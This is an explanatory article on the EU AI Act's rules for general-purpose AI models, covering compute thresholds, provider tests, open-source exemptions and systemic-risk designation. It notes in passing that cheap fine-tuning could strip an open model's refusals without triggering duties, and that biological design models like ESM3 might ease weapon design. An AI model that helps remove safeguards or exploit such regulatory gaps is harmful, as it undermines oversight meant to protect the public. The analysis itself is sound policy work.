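# Obligations for general-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act and why they are seen as core safeguards

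## What Chapter V is and where it sits in the AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Chapter V, Articles 51 to 56, sets duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These models can perform many different tasks and be built into other companies' products; the best known are the large language models behind chatbots. Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duties apply to any provider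 that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises these providers through its AI Office.

### Models and systems

An AI model is a trained component. A large language model, for example, takes in text and produces a likely continuation. By itself, it has no interface, user accounts or specific purpose. An AI system is a working product or service that uses AI, and a model becomes part of a system once someone adds an interface or other components.

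Suppose company A trains a language model. It adds a chat window, stored conversations and content filters, and offers the result to the public as a chatbot. It also sells access to the model through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its output. Company B buys this access and builds a recruitment tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The chatbot and the recruitment tool are two systems built on one model. A is the provider of the model and the chatbot. B is the provider of the recruitment tool and, because it builds on a model, also a downstream provider. An employer that uses the tool to fill a vacancy is a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation or person using a system professionally.

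*Recital 97*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, states that the notion of a general-purpose model should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems" for the sake of legal certainty. The terms are still easy to confuse. Under the European Commission's *Recital 100*, a system that can serve a variety of purposes because it contains a general-purpose model is a "general-purpose AI system". A's chatbot fits that description, but Chapter V covers only A's model, and the chatbot falls under the rules for systems.

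Most AI models fall outside Chapter V. *General-purpose AI models*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, contrasts general-purpose models with specialised ones, which developers train for a single narrow task. The Act has no specific rules for specialised models, as *Zooming in on AI*, from the legal news service JD Supra, points out. For instance, a model that just detects faulty welds comes under the Act only once it is part of an AI system.

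### The parts of the Act

Article 1(2) lists what the Act covers (AGORA's *EU AI Act*, 2024, an archived copy of the original text). Four chapters contain the main rules for AI products, and the rest deal with supervision, penalties, support for innovation and similar matters.

Chapter II bans certain practices. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted scraping of face images to build recognition databases. The ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, took effect only in December 2026.

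Chapter III regulates high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it plays a role in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift (Annex I), or because it is used in a sensitive area, such as recruitment, credit scoring or exam marking (Annex III). These systems face the heaviest requirements, including an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Chapter IV is about transparency. Its single article, Article 50, requires, among other things, that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, that synthetic content carry a machine-readable mark, and that deepfakes be disclosed as such.

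All three chapters start from what a system does or what it is for. B's recruitment tool is high-risk because it sorts applicants. If B had used the same language model to write birthday poems, Chapter III would not apply. This approach depends on a product's "intended purpose", but a language model has no single purpose from which a regulator could determine its risk. According to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lawmakers gave general-purpose AI a separate chapter because its risks depend on context, so they could not put it into one risk class.

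Chapter V is the only chapter that attaches duties to the model itself, whatever its later use. A must document its language model whether customers use it to screen job applicants or write poems. A can't avoid the duties by keeping the model to itself and offering only the chatbot, because a model also reaches the market when its provider integrates it into a system, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines. Article 25(4), which is outside Chapter V, also applies to model suppliers, but only when they supply a model for a high-risk system. They must then agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

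Supervision is divided the same way. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most systems, though the AI Office also oversees many systems built on a model developed by the same company or corporate group. In the example, A would normally answer to the AI Office for its model and its chatbot, and B would answer to a national authority.

Chapter V has six articles. The Commission publishes their current wording page by page, under titles such as *Article 51* and *Article 53*.

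- Article 51 sets the test for systemic risk: a model meets it through its capabilities, which the law presumes above a threshold of training compute, or through a Commission decision.
- Article 52 sets the procedure: the provider notifies the Commission and may argue that its model does not present systemic risks, and the Commission publishes a list of the models that do.
- Article 53 contains the duties of all providers on documentation, information for downstream providers, copyright and the training summary, and exempts open-source models without systemic risk from part of them.
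- Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, again with an exception for open-source models without systemic risk.
- Article 55 adds the duties for models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.
- Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which help providers to show that they comply.

### From the 2021 proposal to the 2024 law

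The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 contained none of this. It placed its main documentation and accountability duties on high-risk AI, which it defined by use. A developer whose product had no set use would have become responsible only if it significantly modified or adapted the product for a high-risk purpose. Under that scheme, B alone would have carried the duties for the recruitment tool.

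The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, took a different position on 6 December 2022, a week after the release of ChatGPT. It added Title IA to the draft to cover AI that can serve many purposes, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. The original developers would have some duties, which the Commission would specify later. A developer would be exempt if it excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions or accompanying information and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse.

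*Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023), published in April 2023 by a group of researchers and policy specialists, opposed both the original exemption and the Council's disclaimer. It argued that some harms begin with the original developer's data and design choices. Language models can produce hate speech, and they can memorise and repeat phone numbers or medical documents from their training data, whatever product a later company builds with them. Later companies usually cannot inspect the training data or find out what the developer failed to test. A rule covering only the finished product would therefore place responsibility on the companies least able to meet it, while the developer profited from their sales. The paper compared the Council's disclaimer to online privacy notices, which satisfy a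 formal requirement but inform almost nobody. It also called for a definition that reached well beyond chatbots, and warned against writing narrow benchmarks into the law while the science of evaluation was unsettled.

More than 50 people and organisations signed in support, according to the AI Now Institute's *GPAI is high risk, should not be excluded from EU AI Act*. The brief overstated one point when it said that such harms can "only" be addressed in the model, since B can filter its tool's output and test the tool for bias. But B cannot examine or change how A trained the model, so the argument does hold for training.

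The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It used the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data at scale, designed for generality of output and adaptable to many tasks. A new Article 28b put duties directly on providers of these models, with further duties for generative AI. *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023), by the law firm Sidley, explained that foundation models would not count as high-risk by default. They would have their own rules, and the final Act kept this approach.

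The last serious resistance came from France, Germany and Italy, which agreed on a joint paper in November 2023, according to *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (Inquirer Technology, 2023). They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. Developers would publish model cards, short documents on how a model works and what its capabilities and limits are, and a governance body could check them. There would be no sanctions at first, but they could be introduced later if developers broke the code. The governments argued that the risk lies in the application of AI and not in the technology, the opposite of what the researchers had written in April. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, also made an industrial policy argument, saying Europe had to regulate only applications if it wanted to play in the top league. On 28 November,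 AI experts warned the German government in an open letter that an Act without foundation models would be a historic failure.

Negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission met on 6 December 2023 and settled the matter within the first 22 hours of talks. The news service Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. The overall deal followed on 9 December. *The AI Act is coming*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, described two levels of rules, with some for all foundation models and more for particularly powerful "systemic" ones. The compromise applied the additional duties to the most capable models, rather than to models that generate content, as Parliament had proposed. Article 56 provided for codes, but as a way to comply with binding duties and no longer as a replacement for them. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21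 May.

### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026, and the dates below include its changes.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Chapter V apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce Chapter V; the transparency rules of Article 50 apply |
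| 2 December 2026 | The new ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material applies |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties for high-risk uses in Annex III apply |
| 2 August 2028 | The duties for high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I apply |

As originally worded, *Article 113* applied Chapter V from 2 August 2025 but delayed Article 101, which covers fines for model providers. Providers of new models therefore had a year in which the duties bound them but the Commission could not fine them. That year ended on 2 August 2026, the date the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives for the start of enforcement for general-purpose models.

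The Omnibus did not change these dates. It did postpone the high-risk duties, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. According to recital 40, lawmakers postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time. The new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards appear, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension.

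Because of the postponement, B has no high-risk duties for the recruitment tool until December 2027. Until then, Chapter V is the only part of the Act that requires anyone to document the AI inside the tool, and that duty falls on A. If A released its language model before 2 August 2025, it has until August 2027 to comply.

The Act also treats older models and older high-risk systems differently. An older model must comply by the 2027 deadline even if its provider never changes it. An older high-risk system comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. B could therefore launch its tool in November 2027, keep the design unchanged and sell it to private employers without ever meeting the high-risk requirements. The underlying model would still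 be subject to Chapter V.

### Law, guidelines, Code and standards

The Act's articles and annexes are binding and, because the Act is an EU regulation, apply directly in every member state. The Commission can change some parts of the Act, such as the compute threshold in Article 51 and the lists of required documentation, through delegated acts, which are also binding. Either the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act, normally within three months.

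The recitals, the numbered explanations before the articles, are not legally binding, although courts use them to interpret the articles. This affects the distinction between model and system. Article 3 defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", but the explanation that a model needs further components to become a system comes from recital 97, which is not legally binding, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) notes.

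The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how it interprets Chapter V, including who counts as the provider, when a model is on the market and when a modification creates a new model. They do not bind providers or courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU ultimately decides what the Act means. They still matter in practice because the Commission alone enforces the chapter.

The Code of Practice, also from July 2025, is voluntary and explains how providers can meet Articles 53 and 55. Providers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but EU lawmakers, in recital 41 of the Omnibus, described the legal effect of such codes as limited.

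Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Like the Code, they are voluntary, but they have a stronger legal effect. A company that follows one has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must assume it complies with the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on codes until a harmonised standard is available. A provider may decline both, but it must then show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same duties.

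## Which models are covered and which count as carrying systemic risk

Chapter V applies to a company if its AI model is general-purpose, the company counts as the provider, and the model is on the EU market. A further test then determines whether the model carries systemic risk and comes under the stricter duties.

Most of these tests rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In its non-binding guidelines, the Commission expects a model trained with more than about 10^23 FLOP to be general-purpose. The Act itself sets a threshold a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP, above which it presumes that a model's capabilities are high enough for systemic risk.

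### General-purpose models

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the provider releases the model, but excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It contains no measure of generality and no minimum number of tasks.

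The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rule of thumb with two conditions. Training must have taken more than 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language (speech or text, including computer code), images from text, or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and recital 98 of the Act treats a billion of them as a sign of generality. The Commission set the output condition because it believes that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

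The law firm Freshfields points out that the draft guidelines had set the threshold at 10^22 FLOP. The final version therefore covers fewer models. The Commission explained that its reference models below 10^23 FLOP came from academic groups and non-profits, which had trained them only for research.

Both conditions are indicative, so there are exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech meets them, but it isn't general-purpose because it does one narrow job. The Commission excludes models that only sharpen images or only write songs for the same reason. A model for chess or weather forecasting doesn't meet the output condition. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can perform a wide range of tasks.

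Under the guidelines, a model begins with its large pre-training run, in which it learns general abilities from a large body of data. Any changes the provider makes afterwards, before or after release, are part of the same model. A company that turns one pre-trained model into five specialised versions therefore still has one model under Chapter V.

### Estimating training compute

Providers may choose their own method of estimating compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For many large language models, the European Commission accepts a simple approximation:

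compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes. For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to correct the parameters, which gives the factor of six. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

Suppose company A's language model from the previous section has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is well above the threshold for general-purpose models but below the one for systemic risk. If A later trains a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, the result is 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the systemic-risk threshold. The table lists these two models alongside two of the Commission's examples.

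| Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP | Below 10^23 |
| 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP | Just above 10^23 |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Between 10^23 and 10^25 |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 |

The first two rows show that model size and training compute are only loosely related. The larger model falls below the Commission's compute threshold and the smaller one above it, because the smaller one was trained on about eleven times as much data. Recital 98's billion-parameter yardstick would reverse these results.

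A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on processors with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The computation that counts as training depends on the threshold. For the lower threshold, a provider counts only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, it counts all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic training data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. The Commission excludes safety tests, failed experiments and the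 training of separate reward models, which score a model's answers while it learns. It also excludes the training of the "parent" model in distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one.

### Providers and companies that modify a model

The provider is the organisation or person that brings a model to market under its own name or brand, even if it charges nothing. It may have built the model itself or paid someone else to build it. A company that hires another firm to train a model and releases it under its own name is therefore the provider. It remains the provider if it uploads the model to a public repository, and the site hosting the model does not become one. When a consortium commissions a model, the European Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, but decides case by case.

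A company can also become a provider by changing someone else's model. Suppose B trains A's model further on CVs and job advertisements to improve its recruitment tool. The Act doesn't specify when such fine-tuning makes B a provider. In the Commission's view, the change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as an indicator, with B becoming a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used for the original model.

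For A's 70-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train the whole model on another 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens would take about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one fifteen-thousandth of the original compute, so ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it and describes the test as mainly forward-looking.

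If B doesn't know how much compute A used and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold replaces the one-third calculation. This threshold is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model carries systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. For A's model, the fixed threshold is about 63 times lower than the true third, and B would reach it after training on about 80 billion tokens. B could therefore become a provider by accident much more easily if A kept its compute secret.

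A modifier that becomes a provider must document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties for such models.

The one-third test works worst for dangerous changes that need little compute. With a tiny fraction of the original compute, a company could fine-tune an openly available model to stop refusing harmful requests. The European Commission's underlying criterion is a significant change in systemic risk, which such fine-tuning could cause, and the one-third figure is only an indicator. Yet the Commission says in its FAQ that companies that modify models become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it equates with passing one third.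 A company that relied on the FAQ would conclude that this fine-tuning gave it no duties under Chapter V.

### The EU market and models kept for internal use

A model reaches the EU market when someone first supplies it there in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. This can happen through an API, a download, a cloud service, a mobile app or a copy on a customer's own servers.

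Suppose A, an American company, supplies its model outside the EU to B, which uses it in a recruitment tool sold in the EU. The European Commission interprets this as placing the model on the EU market, with A as its provider. A can prevent this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use of the model in the EU, including use inside other companies' products. If B still sells the tool in the EU, B becomes the model's provider and has to document a training process it never saw, which gives B a good reason to choose another supplier.

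According to the guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally still counts as being on the market if its work is essential to something the company supplies to others, or if that work affects people's rights in the EU. An insurer that built its own language model and used it to decide customers' claims would be covered, but by implication a company that used one only to draft internal memos would not.

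This test matters because the leading AI companies' strongest models are unreleased. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model has learned to predict text before any further training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published it in December 2026 in response to a similar publication by OpenAI. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the most capable model Anthropic has released. OpenAI's data also include an unreleased model from November.

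Whether Chapter V covers such models depends on how the companies use them, and one important use is AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the acceleration, with some uncertainty, to AI doing research on AI. If an internal model does much of the work on the next commercial model, it is arguably essential to that product. But a company could go on selling its existing products without the internal model, and Article 3(63) expressly excludes models used for research and development before release. It is also unclear how a model that only engineers in California use could be on the EU market, and the guidelines don't settle any of these questions.

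Counting a model's life from its pre-training onwards narrows the gap for models kept in-house. If a company trained a released model further and kept the improved version in-house, the two versions would count as one model and the duties would cover both. A new pre-training run produces a separate model, however, and the sharp drop in loss suggests that Anthropic's November model came from one. A company that plans to release such a model must still notify the Commission early, often before training ends. The clearest gap is for a model that a company uses only for research and never plans to release.

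### What open-source models escape

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for downstream providers, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative inside it. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, because publishing a model reveals little about the data used to train it. These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk.

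Many models that their developers describe as open wouldn't qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. The licence must allow anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A licence fails this test if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or requires extra permission once a product passes a certain number of users. The provider may ask for credit, or require others to share their versions on the same terms. The European Commission also accepts restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights, if they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups of users.

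The provider must also publish the model's parameters, information on its architecture, and information on how to use it, including its capabilities and limitations. It may not charge for the model. The Commission also rules out making money from it indirectly, either by offering it only on the provider's own website and showing advertisements there, or by demanding users' personal data and using it for anything other than security. Optional paid support and premium versions are acceptable.

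A's duties therefore depend on the terms of its licence. If A publishes its 70-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence, it needs only the copyright policy and the training summary, but if it adds a ban on commercial use, all the ordinary duties apply.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". This standard rises as the best models improve, and the European Commission confirms that it isn't a fixed level of capability.

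Article 51 classifies a model as carrying systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it judges to be equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include compute, the model's inputs and outputs, its performance in evaluations and how many people and businesses use it.

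A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before the large pre-training run begins. Provider A would estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its 405-billion-parameter model during planning, and the two weeks would start then. In its notification, A would have to give this figure to two significant digits and explain how it calculated it. If the estimate were below 10^25 FLOP, A would have to monitor its actual compute use throughout training and afterwards, because later fine-tuning also counts.

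A can use the notification to argue that its model is an exception and doesn't carry systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on A. It might show, with benchmark results or forecasts, that the model is less capable than its compute suggests and isn't among the most advanced. A can't rely on its safety measures, because the Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the risks those safeguards address. The measures count only towards A's later duty to limit risk.

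Raising these arguments doesn't suspend the stricter duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties have applied since the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the duties end when it informs A. A must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model as carrying systemic risk later.

For a designated model, the duties start when the provider learns of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new and detailed reasons. The Commission can also designate a model if the provider should have notified the Commission about it and didn't. The duties then date back to when the model qualified, and the provider risks a fine.

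A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP still meets the first condition of Article 51, and is subject to the stricter duties, if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning that it matches the most advanced models. But in the Commission's reading, only compute currently triggers the duty to notify, either through the 10^25 threshold or through a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The developer of an unusually efficient new model could therefore be subject to the stricter duties without having to notify the Commission.

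### How well compute tracks capability

The main advantage of compute is that a developer can calculate it before the model exists. Benchmark results are available only after training has begun, and developers and regulators can disagree about which ones matter. Compute also combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number. The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but defends it as the most suitable approach for now.

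One weakness of the compute threshold is that training keeps getting more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms make training about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today would take about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP in two years. After about two years and seven months, it would take 10^23 FLOP, the level at which a model starts to count as general-purpose.

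How serious this is depends on the threshold's purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models of the day, it doesn't need to catch a new model that only matches the best of two years ago. The problem is real if the threshold is meant to catch any model that can do a certain amount of harm. A model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when training an equivalent would take about a thirty-sixth of the compute. The definition of high-impact capabilities follows the first approach. People who worry about dangerous capabilities spreading to models trained with less compute want the second, and a single fixed threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

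Distillation adds to the difficulty. A developer could train a large model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and use it to teach a much smaller one. The small model's total includes the compute used to train it and to generate any private synthetic data for it with the large model. It doesn't include the compute used to train the large model, even though most of the small model's ability came from that training.

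Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a December statement by Anthropic's Kaplan that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. These models could still exceed the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, fits Kaplan's description but used nine times the threshold amount. Kaplan added that many took "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP, which could mean half that amount, still above the threshold, or a twentieth, which is below it.

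The wording also allows for exceptions among the largest models. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error from scores on its answers. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement is compatible with the largest Claude models having used more than 10^26 FLOP.

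Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic had treated that figure as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian law. Since June 2026 it has recommended the EU's figure of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, even though it expects the lower threshold to affect it more than it affects most competitors. McCandlish also argued that rules should take into account what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, not just the size of one training run.

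Kaplan's data on pretraining loss show how much a model can improve after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, and o3's is only slightly lower, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on a capability index that Anthropic uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than all three and scores 137, below both o1 and o3. A limit based on loss would therefore have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The EU measure avoids part of this problem because it includes the compute used for reinforcement learning. But it doesn't measure how well the developer used that compute, so two models with equal totals may differ widely in ability.

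The threshold can also catch too many models. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months. The threshold dates from 2023, when it was close to the limit of what developers could do. As more companies pass it, more models that are far from the most advanced will be presumed to carry systemic risk. Their providers will have to notify the Commission and then either accept the stricter duties or argue that their models don't pose such a risk.

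### ESM3 and the limits of "general-purpose"

Only general-purpose models are tested for systemic risk, so a specialised model can be dangerous and never face the test. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a family of models for designing proteins. A user of ESM3 enters what is known about a protein, such as part of its sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters, for academic research. Versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an API with safety filters.

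The concern is that the same ability could help someone design a biological weapon. The researchers divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They based these judgements on the model's documentation and ran no experiments. They acknowledge that other researchers think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world danger, and that obtaining materials and laboratory access remains a serious obstacle.

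ESM3 produces protein sequences and structures, so it fails the output condition in the Commission's guidelines if "language" means human language. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what Chapter V doesn't cover. The Act itself is less clear. Recital 98 treats a billion parameters as a sign of generality, and even the smallest ESM3 model has more than that. Recital 99 describes typical general-purpose models in terms of text, audio, images and video. Neither recital says whether a model that is versatile within only one field counts as general-purpose.

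Qureshi and colleagues overstate the compute used to train the smallest version. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the 10^23 threshold, but 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite give only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. Reaching the higher figure would have taken about 165 passes through that data. The figure probably belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the smallest version, which anyone can download, meets neither of the Commission's conditions, and the case for covering it is weaker than the paper suggests.

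The paper identifies a real obstacle to designating ESM3. Article 51 lets the Commission designate only "a general-purpose AI model", so if ESM3 isn't one, the Commission can't designate it under Annex XIII, however dangerous it may be. This holds even though lawmakers evidently had such models in mind, since Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output.

The simplest remedy in the paper is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly and then designate ESM3. This is legally possible because the guidelines allow for exceptional models that fail both conditions but still count as general-purpose. The Commission would have to argue that generating sequences, predicting structures and annotating functions are distinct tasks rather than forms of one task, and the Court of Justice might disagree. The paper proposes combining this step with a revision of the guidelines,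 which the Commission can make alone. A more secure solution is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate dangerous models whether or not they are general-purpose, but that requires new legislation. The paper also suggests adding biological models to the EU's export controls. These remedies all come late for the smallest ESM3, because restricting access now wouldn't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

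### What the Commission has done with its powers

For general-purpose models, the Act addresses the criticism of the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can designate a capable model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk. Article 51(3) also directs the Commission to adopt delegated acts that change the threshold or add benchmarks when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary. The Commission could lower the threshold to cover efficient models, or raise it to exempt models that are no longer among the most advanced, though raising it would carry its own risks.

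The Commission has known about the problem for some time. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities but moved work on the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The Commission's consolidated text of Article 51, current to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and there is no sign of a later change.

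There is also no confirmed public record of a designation as of early December 2026. The scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began in August, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The AI Office took its first formal step on 29 August, when it requested information from providers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Until the Commission adds benchmarks to the compute threshold, it will have to find efficient models below 10^25 FLOP itself or rely on the panel's alerts.

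## What every provider must document and disclose

Article 53(1) places four duties on every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model carries systemic risk. Each duty requires a document for different readers.

| Duty | Document | Who receives it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(a) | Technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | Check how the provider built the model |
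| Article 53(1)(b) | Information for downstream providers | Companies that build systems on the model | Integrate the model and meet their own duties |
| Article 53(1)(c) | Copyright policy | The AI Office, on request | Check how the provider handles copyright and opt-outs |
| Article 53(1)(d) | Summary of training content | The public | See what kinds of data the provider used and assert their rights |

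Open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the duties in points (a) and (b).

### Technical documentation for the authorities

Company A must write technical documentation for its language model and keep the documentation up to date. It must provide the documents when the AI Office requests them, for itself or on behalf of a national authority, but doesn't have to file them otherwise.

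The documentation must explain how A trained and tested the model and give the evaluation results. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) sets the minimum content. A must describe the model's architecture, the training methods and the reasons for its main design choices. It must also state where the data came from, how much it used, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and bias. Finally, it must report the compute used, the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

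The AI Office can use the compute figure to check whether a provider has classified its model correctly. A's 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, so A does not have to notify anyone. The AI Office could still request the documentation and examine how A arrived at that number.

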